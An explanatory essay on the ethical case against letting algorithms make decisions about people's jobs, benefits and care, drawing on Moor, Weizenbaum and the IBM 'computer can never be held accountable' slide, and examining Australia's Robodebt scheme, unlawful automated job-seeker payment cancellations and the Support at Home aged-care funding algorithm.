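# The ethical case against handing decisions about people's livelihoods and welfare to algorithms

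## What it means to hand a decision to an algorithm, and the argument against it

Employers, insurers, companies and governments use algorithms to decide, or all but decide, who gets or loses a job, who receives care or benefits, and what happens to customers who fall behind on payments. An algorithm here is any formal procedure that turns data about a person into a score, a class, a recommendation or a decision, including fixed formulas, statistical models and language models. The ethical case against handing over these decisions holds that deciders owe the people affected someone who can explain the decision, listen to them and correct it if it is wrong. Computer scientists and philosophers were already debating this in the 1970s.

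Suppose a hotel chain tells each of its managers to cut four jobs. Judith, who runs one of the hotels, has software that scores every employee from 0 to 100 on how much the hotel would lose without them. She dismisses the four people with the lowest scores. One of them is Tom, a porter, who scored 31 mainly because he had missed eleven weeks of work after breaking his wrist lifting a guest's trunk. The software had a record of his absence but not of its cause. It used days worked as a proxy for Tom's worth to the hotel. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what matters.

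### Four arrangements

Whether Judith handed the decision over depends on what the software did and on what would have happened if she had done nothing or disagreed.

| Arrangement | What the software does | If Judith does nothing | If Judith disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows a score and attendance figures for each employee | Tom keeps his job | She acts on her own view |
| Recommends | Names four people for dismissal | Tom keeps his job | She names other people |
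| Decides subject to override | Issues four notices that take effect on Friday | Tom loses his job | She cancels the notice before Friday |
| Decides finally | Issues four notices | Tom loses his job | Tom still loses his job |

An override is the power of the person handling a case to replace the algorithm's output with their own decision. The chain's handbook may give Judith that power, but her working conditions may keep her from using it. Perhaps she has twenty minutes for forty names, or the regional office questions her only when she departs from the list. Her signature is then nominal review, a formal human sign-off that rarely changes the outcome. To outsource a decision is to have the algorithm's output settle the case, officially or in practice. A chain can therefore outsource a decision even to software that officially only recommends.

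Even without such pressure, people show automation bias, which means they tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, or stop looking for other evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, thinks this danger is serious enough that courts should not use risk scores in criminal sentencing at all. But it also cites a study of judges in Kentucky in which scores changed the judges' decisions only briefly before old habits returned. Deference should therefore be measured in each setting. It is hard to infer from agreement alone, because a manager who accepts every recommendation may have stopped thinking or may have checked each one and found it sound.

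James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that computers can make decisions, which some writers deny. He distinguished a narrow sense of making a decision, which is simply selecting a course of action, as a coin toss can do, from a broad sense that includes investigating and weighing the options first. Moor held that computers could decide in the broad sense too. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a polynomial, adjusted the polynomial's weights as it played, and eventually beat a champion. He also distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide, which comes from position and authority. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one at a time has the power. When an organisation gives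 a computer such power, Moor wrote, it delegates control.

Under other definitions, software chooses without deciding. *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (2011) defines a decision as an action by an agent who is responsible for it, and treats picking an option from a menu as only a choice. *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012) adds that a decider must act in a role that gives its decisions weight with others, and says it is hard to imagine an artificial agent in such a role unless it impersonates a human. Much of this disagreement is about words. Tom loses his job because the hotel chain puts the software's output into effect, whatever we call that output, and "decides" in the table means only that the output is put into effect.

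The choice of words does matter when it hides the people who made a decision. Moor imagined a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which 20% of the staff have the least seniority. People chose the figure and the seniority rule. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, divide a decision system into components, which helps to identify where people made the choices. One component frames the problem, another generates possible solutions, and another picks one, and an organisation can automate each to a different degree. In the hotel case, head office framed the problem by ordering four dismissals at every hotel, however busy it was, and the software generated the list. Even if Judith had total freedom over the last step, she could still have no say in whether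 anyone needed to go.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, answer for it, and, if it was wrong, face consequences and put things right. Someone is morally responsible for what was done if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise remedy it, and it can exist without blame.

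Tom's dismissal shows that liability, blame and accountability don't always go together. If a tribunal orders the chain to compensate him, the chain is liable, even if everyone who worked on the case acted in good faith. If Judith knew about the wrist and kept quiet, she deserves blame, though the tribunal may never order her to pay anything. If she had taken over the hotel that same week and could not have known, blaming her would be unfair. The chain could still make it her duty to explain the dismissal to Tom, look into his complaint and get him reinstated, and she would then be accountable without being at fault. The chain could also meet its liability by sending Tom a settlement cheque and a confidentiality clause, but he would still not know why he lost his job.

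The software itself helped to cause the dismissal. Moor said that computers in general are causally responsible for their decisions, but not legally or morally responsible. "One cannot sue a computer," he wrote. Bellenguez and colleagues reach a similar view. They define being responsible as being in charge of answering for a decision, whether by justifying it, amending it or bearing the consequences, which amounts to accountability. In their view, only an autonomous, voluntary and conscious agent can do that, and algorithms are none of these.

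Bellenguez and colleagues divide the humans involved into analysts, who design the algorithm, and decision-makers, who use it. Analysts write rules in advance for the usual case and cannot foresee every exception. Decision-makers know the exceptions from experience, but nobody can fully write that knowledge down for the analysts. Bellenguez and colleagues compare it to Aristotle's practical wisdom. Problems arise when each group assumes that the other will handle a hard case. The firm that sold the staffing software may have assumed that managers would correct for injuries, while Judith assumed that the score already accounted for them. Some philosophers hold that such harms can leave a responsibility gap, in which it seems unfair to blame anyone.

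### The argument

The case against outsourcing can be set out in four steps.

1. Decisions about people's livelihood and welfare do serious harm when they are wrong.
2. Whoever arranges such decisions therefore owes the people affected someone who can give them reasons, hear them and answer for the result.
3. An algorithm can do none of this.
4. So a person with real power over the outcome must decide, and must answer for the decision.

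Hardly anyone disputes the opening claim, that losing a job or a care package is serious. It mostly limits the argument's scope, since nobody thinks a film recommendation calls for a hearing. The demand for reasons is more contentious. It gets support from Moor's distinction between decisions with clear standards and those with fuzzy ones, although he opposed general bans on computer decisions. A bettor's horse either wins or loses, so if he keeps picking winners, it hardly matters whether he can explain how. The standards for a professor's grades are fuzzy. Nobody can count the correct ones, so an assessor has to look at the justifications instead. Choosing which porter to dismiss also has fuzzy standards, so neither Tom nor anyone else could tell from a long record of past dismissals whether this one was right.

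The claim that an algorithm can do none of this is too strong, because software can give reasons to some extent. Moor described MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on antimicrobial drugs for infected patients. It used more than 200 rules and could explain to the physician why it requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts accepted its recommended therapy in 75% of cases. A language model can now write Tom a fluent letter about his dismissal and respond to his reply, although nothing guarantees that the letter matches the calculation behind his score. But the staffing software cannot answer for the result. It loses nothing by apologizing to Tom and has no money of its own for back pay, so any repair he receives will come from people.

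Hearing falls between these two. Contesting a decision means learning the reasons for it and disputing them before someone who listens and has the power to change it. A programmer could correct the error by adding a form that raises Tom's score to 58 when he enters "injured at work". Supporters and critics of the argument disagree about whether anyone would then have heard him, and the answer depends on what one thinks a hearing is for.

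The argument is weakest at its last step. Even if the software had dismissed Tom, the chain could make a director answerable to him, with the job of explaining each dismissal, hearing appeals within a week and reinstating people. The argument excludes that arrangement only if answering to him afterwards is not enough. One reason to accept this further claim is that a remedy can come too late, for instance after Tom has missed his rent and lost his flat. Another is that a director who had no part in the decision can tell him only that his score was low, which he already knew.

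These reasons support two versions of the conclusion. In the strict version, a person must make the decision, and software may only inform or recommend. In the modest version, software may decide first, provided that someone with the time, information and authority to override it reviews the case before the harm is done. Both versions rule out final decisions by software and decisions with only nominal review. They disagree about decisions that such a reviewer can override, and which version is preferable depends largely on how often reviewers actually override the software.

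### Reasons that depend on results, and reasons that do not

The argument rests partly on what goes wrong when organisations hand decisions over. Algorithms make errors, often because they use a poor proxy, and they repeat those errors at scale. A manager who resents absentees harms the staff of one hotel, but a score with the same flaw affects every hotel in the chain on the same day. The errors can also be hard to correct once a system is running.

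EFF points to Indiana, where an algorithm classed incomplete welfare paperwork as "failure to cooperate". By EFF's account, one million people were denied food stamps, health care or cash benefits over three years. One of them, Omega Young, could not afford her medication and died on 1 March 2009, the day before she won her appeal. The case illustrates error, scale and slow correction. But EFF does not say how many of the million were eligible, or how often caseworkers had wrongly refused people before, so the figure alone does not show that the algorithm did worse than caseworkers. EFF concludes that the greater the potential harm, the less appropriate it is to ask an algorithm to decide. High stakes make a caseworker's mistakes worse too, so this conclusion holds only if the algorithm's mistakes are more frequent, more severe or harder to undo.

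The remaining support for the argument concerns respect and does not depend on results. Even if the score was right about Tom, and a careful manager would have picked him anyway, he could still complain that nobody spoke to him before taking away his living. His complaint is that the chain treated him as an entry to sort, not as a person to whom it owed a justification. Bellenguez and colleagues report a Kantian form of this complaint from the literature on operational research, the discipline that builds mathematical tools for planning. It holds that an analyst who models a group of people to reach a client's chosen goal treats them as means, when Kant's principle requires always treating them as ends.

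Each kind of reason calls for different evidence. Error rates, comparisons with human deciders and the outcomes of appeals can confirm or defeat the worries about results, and a better algorithm or a faster appeal may remove them. Accuracy studies cannot show that Tom was heard. That depends on whether anybody with power over the case read his file, listened to him and could have changed the outcome, and it takes a moral argument to establish how much this matters. The complaint is also not limited to software, since Tom could make it if a manager dismissed him on a hunch, by text message, or if Judith worked through the analyst's model with pencil and paper.

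### Weizenbaum, and a slide from IBM

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, gave reasons of both kinds. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, when his secretary first tried the program, she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. He was alarmed that people would confide in such a simple program, and he spent much of his later career asking what computers should not do.

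*On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) concerns large government and military systems that teams of programmers built over many years before moving on. By the time the systems came into use, no one person or small group understood them. Weizenbaum thought that decisions therefore came to rest on criteria that nobody knew explicitly and nobody dared to change for fear of breaking the system. "No human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, he wrote, leaving no basis on which to challenge it. His father used to settle arguments with the words "it is written", but the young Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its human author, infer the author's values and disagree, whereas the new systems had no author in that sense.

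This is an early and exact account of why a person might be unable to contest a decision, but it does not cover every algorithm. Weizenbaum exempted programs built on explicit theory, such as the mathematics program Mathlab, because anyone who disputes a result can look up the theory behind it. For the same reason, his complaint would not apply to a points formula that fits on one page, even if the formula were unfair.

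Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) went further and distinguished deciding from choosing. The Social Science Research Council's summary, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes deciding as a computational activity that people can ultimately program, and choice as the product of judgment, which takes in non-mathematical factors such as emotion. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) restates this as a contrast between calculating to reach a binary decision and judging to make a moral choice. (The 2011 and 2012 papers on decision taking use the two words almost the other way round.) In Weizenbaum's sense, finding the four lowest scores in a hotel is deciding, while determining whether to dismiss a man for an absence his job caused is choosing.

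*The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes at length the boldest passage, in which Weizenbaum grants that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these might even be "correct". He argues that people still ought not to give them the task, because the decisions would rest "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept." No improvement in accuracy could meet that objection. A further extract, in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), is more cautious. It says that since we do not now have ways of making computers wise, we ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The word "now" implies that the ban would lapse if computers became wise, which is hard to reconcile with "always and necessarily". Weizenbaum seems to have held both views, but only under the cautious one could evidence change the conclusion.

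Weizenbaum's critics attacked his bolder claim. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, replied that using programs as psychotherapists "would be moral if it would cure people." Weizenbaum had compared computers to outsiders in a foreign culture, and Moor answered that an informed outsider can be perfectly competent. A visiting physician, for example, may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community. Moor added that Weizenbaum never said whether the unacceptable "bases" were the machine's internal workings or the justifications it could offer, and had shown neither to be unacceptable in every case. The physician comparison seems right about competence, but it has less force against the complaint about being heard, since a patient can question the visiting physician, and the physician has to face the family if the treatment fails.

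The best-known statement of the whole position is a slide that reads "A computer can never be held accountable", and below that, "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision". Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software, collected what people know about its origin in *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025). He believes that a Twitter user called @bumblebike first shared the image online, in February 2017. That user said it came from an internal IBM training in 1979, and later said that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the original. Another correspondent told Willison that someone had found it while going through their father's work documents. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, which may mean little, because branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. Only one person's account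 therefore supports the date and source, and there is no sign that the slide expressed company policy.

The slide's argument is missing the same step as the longer version, because it assumes that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Moor's article appeared in the year the slide is attributed to. He accepted that computers bear no legal or moral responsibility, and concluded that wherever a computer decides, humans have a continuing duty to ask how its competence has been demonstrated and why using it serves our values better than a human decision would. He feared that economic incentives would discourage people from asking these questions. The only decisions he would always forbid to computers are those about our basic goals and values.

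### Objections

Much of the disagreement turns on facts that actual cases can supply. The main objections are these.

- An algorithm may err less often than the people it replaces, so that insisting on a human decision costs some people a job or care that they should have had.
- A power to override can itself do harm, as in Moor's imagined world of computer-driven cars where the accident rate soars whenever humans take over.
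- Human deciders often give no reasons and listen to nobody, so an applicant may fare no better with a hurried official than with a score.
- Accountability may have no purpose beyond correcting bad behaviour, which, as a comment on the blog of Andy Masley argues, engineers already do to AI systems when they train them.
- The organisation that uses an algorithm may remain fully answerable for it, in which case nothing goes missing when no individual decides.
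- A rule that a human must decide may produce only a nominal reviewer, who takes the blame for outputs that he or she had no real chance to change.
- Human decisions cost money and take time, and people who are waiting for care or benefits suffer from the delay.

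## Robodebt: a formula that charged welfare recipients with debts they did not owe

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to claim back money from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme rested on a calculation that fits on one line, unlike the systems that worried Weizenbaum. Government lawyers and policy staff had pointed out what was wrong with the calculation before the scheme began.

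### How the formula produced a debt

The benefits in question depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid them accordingly. Justice Beach (2026) described how the department later checked those reports in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

1. The department obtained a person's income for a past period, such as a year, from the tax office.
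2. It spread that income evenly over the fortnights in the period.
3. It compared the averaged figure with the earnings the person had reported at the time.
4. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, it told the person to explain the difference.
5. If the person did not explain it well enough, the department declared a debt and collected it from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

A simplified example shows how this goes wrong. Leah earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and is unemployed for the other 13 fortnights of the year. While unemployed, she truthfully reports no earnings and receives A$600 a fortnight in benefits. Suppose recipients can earn A$200 a fortnight (the "free area") before they lose any benefit, and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above that.

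| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Leah's actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Her earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$600 |
| Correct benefit on actual earnings | none | A$600 |
| Benefit according to the formula | not considered | A$200 |

Averaging puts Leah A$800 over the free area every fortnight, which would cut her benefit by A$400. Over 13 fortnights that adds up to a debt of A$5,200, although she received the right amount.

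Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Someone who stays on benefit all year and earns A$0 and A$400 in alternate fortnights should lose A$100 of benefit every second fortnight. Her average is A$200, which equals the free area, so averaging would show no debt even if she had failed to report the money and been overpaid. Large false debts arise when people earn most of their income in fortnights when they are not on benefit, because averaging spreads those earnings into the fortnights when they are on benefit.

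Many recipients had uneven incomes. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry, cites people without standard full-time hours and students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. An earlier article in The Conversation gives the hypothetical example of a graphic designer who found no work for nine months and then earned A$12,000 in three. Averaging would treat her as earning about A$460 in every fortnight of the year, including those when she earned nothing.

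### The burden of proof

A gap between two income figures is a good reason to investigate, but somebody has to check payslips or bank statements to see when the money came in. Under Robodebt, software found the gap and the recipient had to do the checking. According to the same article in The Conversation, debt notices went out without any further human scrutiny. The department had effectively handed the decision to the software, since the debt stood if no official acted and the recipient did not reply.

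Replying could be hard because the scheme covered income from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. A person who received a letter at the end of 2016 might need payslips about six years old, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. If she could not find them, the department treated the averaged figure as proved.

This would have been wrong even if averaging had given the correct debt in 95 cases out of 100. An annual total of A$26,000 does not show what someone earned in any particular fortnight, so it fits an honest report as well as a dishonest one. The department would still have been demanding money from Leah because of a statistic about people like her. Whoever bears the burden of proof also bears the risk that nobody can now establish the truth, and Robodebt put that risk on people with little money and incomplete records. It also put them under suspicion. The inquiry said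 the scheme "made many people feel like criminals", in a passage that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted on the day the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* was published.

Governments require taxpayers to document their deductions and benefit applicants to show that they qualify, partly because people know their own circumstances best. That is a fair reason to ask Leah about her earnings. It is a much weaker reason to reopen, years later, payments that the department had already assessed and made, and it does not justify treating a missing payslip as evidence that she owes A$5,200.

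The latest compensation settlement makes a similar distinction. People who answered a letter, and whose debt the department then calculated from their own information, receive nothing. But people who first got an averaged debt, and were found on recalculation to owe at least as much as the department had taken from them, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the averaged debt caused them loss. A settlement is a compromise, not a ruling on who was wronged, but these terms fit the view that an unproved demand can wrong someone who did owe the money.

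Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. The tribunal rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in numerous cases, Beach notes, but the government kept using it. People who won had their debts removed, while the formula continued to produce the same error for others. This is a serious difficulty for the modest version of the argument against outsourcing, which allows software to decide first if a person can override it, because a reviewer who can overturn a decision in one case may have no power to change the rule that caused the error.

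### Who knew that averaging might be unlawful

In August 2022 a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. Passages of its report quoted by Beach show that officials had legal doubts before the scheme issued its first debt. In late 2014 the Department of Human Services raised the idea of averaging income with the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy. Lawyers at Social Services warned that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. Policy staff added that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong.

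In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, that the plan would need a change in the law. He agreed that they should develop it and look at the necessary legislation. By 3 March officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that said no legislation was required. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

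The Royal Commission found that Morrison knew the plan still involved averaging and knew of his department's earlier advice. He did not ask why that advice had apparently been reversed, and so he "allowed Cabinet to be misled". The Commission also described how pressure for savings spread down through the management of both departments after Morrison had presented himself as a "welfare cop". Alan Tudge became minister for human services in 2016. When criticism grew, he used information about recipients in the media to discourage it. The Commission called this an abuse of power.

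In the Commission's view, it was clear by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and the government should have abandoned it or changed it drastically. That year the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, published a report on the scheme. The Commission concluded that officials had obtained the report by deception. In 2018 the head of Human Services raised concerns about the scheme's legality with the department's chief lawyer, but it ran for another year.

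The Commission's recommendations suggest how legal advice lost its influence. The Commission called for training in lawyers' professional independence. It also recommended that departments not leave legal advice in draft unless they record why, since officials can ignore a draft more easily than a final opinion.

So many people were involved that each could say someone else was responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The minister relied on what officials had written, and officials in one department relied on what the other department told them. But the harm was foreseeable. People at several levels had received warnings that the method was unreliable or unlawful, and some of them had the power to stop it.

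### Repayments, settlements and individual consequences

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Beach, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. In 2020 it decided to cancel every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging. The Federal Court approved a first class-action settlement of about A$112 million in June 2021.

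The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was illegal, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and foresaw or recklessly disregarded the likely harm. Two members of the class action sought to appeal against the first settlement. The parties agreed on a second settlement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal costs and administration.

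Most people who had repaid money can choose a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the assessed payments from mid-2028. A person who received a false debt in 2016 may therefore wait twelve years for an assessed payment. Beach refers to "many documented cases" of deaths connected with a Robodebt, and the settlement now covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death in their family or close circle.

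Robodebt also failed to save money. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) put its net cost at A$565 million. The second settlement, which came later, would bring the total above A$1.1 billion.

Individuals have faced much lighter consequences. The Royal Commission referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026 the NACC found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the 2015 cabinet submission was being prepared. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

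The corruption inquiry cleared the other four, including Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that it attributed to shortcomings in the departments his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. This is compatible with the Royal Commission's criticism of him, because a minister can neglect to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

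On the present evidence, neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted over these findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that a criminal court could not hear key admissions from the investigation, and that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Beach thought that misfeasance by particular officials would have been hard to prove, but that if they had committed it, holding the government liable would have been "smooth sailing". The public pays for the government's liability, and nobody has gone to court as a defendant for designing or defending the scheme.

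### An unlawful policy or a failure of automation

Nataliya Ilyushina, an economist at RMIT University, says in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* that "it is not the machine that failed", but human judgement about what machines could do. Much of the evidence supports her. Officials chose averaging, ministers approved it, and the software carried out the calculation as intended. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists a "Manual Compliance Intervention" as the first of the scheme's four versions, so the scheme began before the department had automated all of it. Leah's A$5,200 debt would have been just as false if clerks had worked it out with a calculator.

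Robodebt's illegality was only part of the wrong. If Parliament had legalised averaging, Leah would still have had to repay money she never owed. Most of the false debts would have been avoided if the department had used the same software to find discrepancies and had staff check payslips before claiming any money. The damage came from letting the software's output settle the case, which is the practice that the argument against outsourcing rules out.

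Automation also made the policy far more harmful than clerks could have made it. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* says the department wanted to make as many interventions in a week as it had usually made in a year. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. At the old pace, senior officials would have had years to learn of the error from tribunal rulings and complaints before it affected hundreds of thousands of people. The software also could not make exceptions. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action".

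An officer who opened Leah's file might have seen that her job ended just before her claim began. Staff did notice problems with the automated scheme. Anna Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, had raised a lack of testing in 2014, and that other staff felt silenced when they spoke up. Some of them left the public service. Staff had lost leverage because a department that uses software to raise debts needs only a few managers to agree, not the cooperation of a clerk for every debt.

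It is uncertain how much that leverage would have helped. Clerks also follow bad rules, and the department did not drop averaging when the process was manual. The Royal Commission put much of the blame on automation but did not treat it as the sole cause. It called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm". It recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published algorithms and a clear path to review, and suggested a body to audit such systems.

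Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such harm. The history of the 2015 proposal partly supports this view. A right of review would have helped Leah contest her debt, but it would not have eased the pressure to find savings that officials were under when they wrote the misleading proposal.

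### The job-seeker payments that a computer cancelled

A later scheme shows how well the government learned these lessons. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined the rules that require unemployed Australians to apply for jobs and attend appointments in return for benefits. People who repeatedly fail to do so enter a penalty zone, where a third failure can end their payment. If that happens, they must wait four weeks and reapply.

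Until April 2022 the law required the government to cancel the payment if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. But nobody changed the computer system, and officials at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, still considered only the excuse. When an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment automatically.

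The Ombudsman found these cancellations, which affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, unlawful. They resulted partly from the kind of mutual assumption that Bellenguez and colleagues describe between analysts and decision-makers. At the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which sets the rules, the policy team thought the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers, who had never meant the amended power to support automatic decisions, thought the policy team understood the new law.

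The scale was small compared with Robodebt, and the department behaved better. It paused the cancellations itself and informed the Ombudsman, although he found a significant delay before the pause. The failures are still hard to excuse so soon after the Royal Commission. Parliament had also ordered the head of DEWR to create a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness and transparency for online employment services. More than three years later, the framework still did not exist because DEWR had postponed it to keep it consistent with wider work on automated decisions, which was a response to the Royal Commission.

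A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined how DEWR was remedying the error. By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid about A$873,000 to 604 people. The Ombudsman judged it unfair that people who wanted more had to find old records to support their claims, when the agencies had made the error. This requirement repeats, on a small scale, the burden that Robodebt placed on its victims. Many of those affected were poorly placed to meet it, since 24% had recorded vulnerabilities such as mental illness or homelessness. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service.

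In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reported that the government also announced A$44 million to repair the system, most of it for "human decision-makers" who would consider individual circumstances. But an official had already looked at the unlawful cancellations, so more staff will help only if they can stop a cancellation as well as record a failure.

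## Australian aged care: a funding algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much the Australian government will spend to help an older person live at home. An assessor, often a clinician, interviews the applicant and enters the answers, but cannot change the result if they think it is wrong. Of the four arrangements in the hotel example, this is closest to the one in which software makes the final decision, although the applicant can ask the government for a review.

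### From the interview to the funding level

The Support at Home programme pays for services such as help with showering, cleaning and cooking. The assessor records the interview in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. The Medical Republic's *Computers still decide who gets care* describes the questionnaire as covering mobility, cognition, daily living and the person's broader circumstances. The tool also includes 11 established clinical tests, which assessors use as needed. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), staff without clinical training can assess people for basic home support, but a comprehensive assessment requires a clinician.

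One algorithm then places the person in one of eight funding levels, and another assigns a priority category, which determines how long they wait. The funding algorithm has three stages, according to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law.

1. It classifies what the person can physically and mentally do.
2. It takes account of how well existing help already meets their needs.
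3. It adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than others with similar abilities and help.

The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two stages. They do not include the regression equations used in the third stage, which give each factor a weight estimated from data.

Funding runs from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level changes a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. If an hour of care costs A$100, a person placed one level too low loses between about one and nearly four hours of help a week.

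An error in the priority category can delay a person's care. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee, lists target waits after an assessment that range from one month to seven or eight months. The median time from first application to the start of ongoing services was 347 days. Someone with a fast-moving disease may lose more from a wrong priority category than from a wrong funding level.

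The Inspector-General's main criticism of the formula is that it gives too much weight to physical independence at the start, so a mobile person may be heading for a low level before the algorithm accounts for dementia. Suppose Ruth, who is 84 and has dementia, can walk, wash and dress herself, but leaves the gas on and has twice got lost near her home. A scale of physical tasks would record her as largely independent, although she cannot safely be left alone.

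### How assessors lost the power to change the result

In 2021 a royal commission on aged care, separate from the one on Robodebt, recommended a single assessment process for the whole system. The department began a three-month trial of the new questionnaire in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then asked Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, whether the data were good enough to build a classification system.

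Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It thought it prudent to run the system for a period before letting it affect anyone's funding, and it treated whether the system could replace the human decision-maker as outside its scope. Its review also noted that assessors rarely completed the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. This gap in the early data is awkward because critics now accuse the formula of overlooking dementia, although the department later had far more assessments to draw on.

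In 2023, the department had not settled whether a person would keep the final say, and Taylor Fry understood that further tests would help to decide this. Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the assessment, told reporters of her "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. In a March 2026 speech (*Senate Speech*), Senator Paul Scarr quoted a critic who appears to be Henderson. The critic called the scoring algorithm "ridiculously simplistic" and said the worst thing the government did was to stop assessors from overriding it.

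The department restricted the override in a new edition of the assessors' manual, released on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. Assessors could still depart from the algorithm to recommend residential care or a short-term programme such as end-of-life care, but they could not use the override to move someone from level 3 to level 4. In its talking points, the department presented this as a clarification that would produce consistent and equitable outcomes. Its staff also prepared for a question that began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the assessors' employers, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first.

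The department relied on rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets the criteria for each funding level. Scarr objected that the rule does not mention overriding. He sits on the parliamentary committee that examined the Rules, and he said that nothing had suggested to its members that guidelines would forbid overrides. The department and Scarr could both be right. The law requires officials to follow the criteria in the Rules when they choose a level. If the criteria yield only one level for each set of answers, officials cannot choose a different one, even though no sentence forbids it. Members of Parliament could therefore have let the Rules pass without noticing that assessors would lose their discretion.

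### What assessors and families report

Complaints began soon after the launch. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), a statement by a charity for people with motor neurone disease, refers to hundreds of complaints and concerns from assessors, families and advocacy groups.

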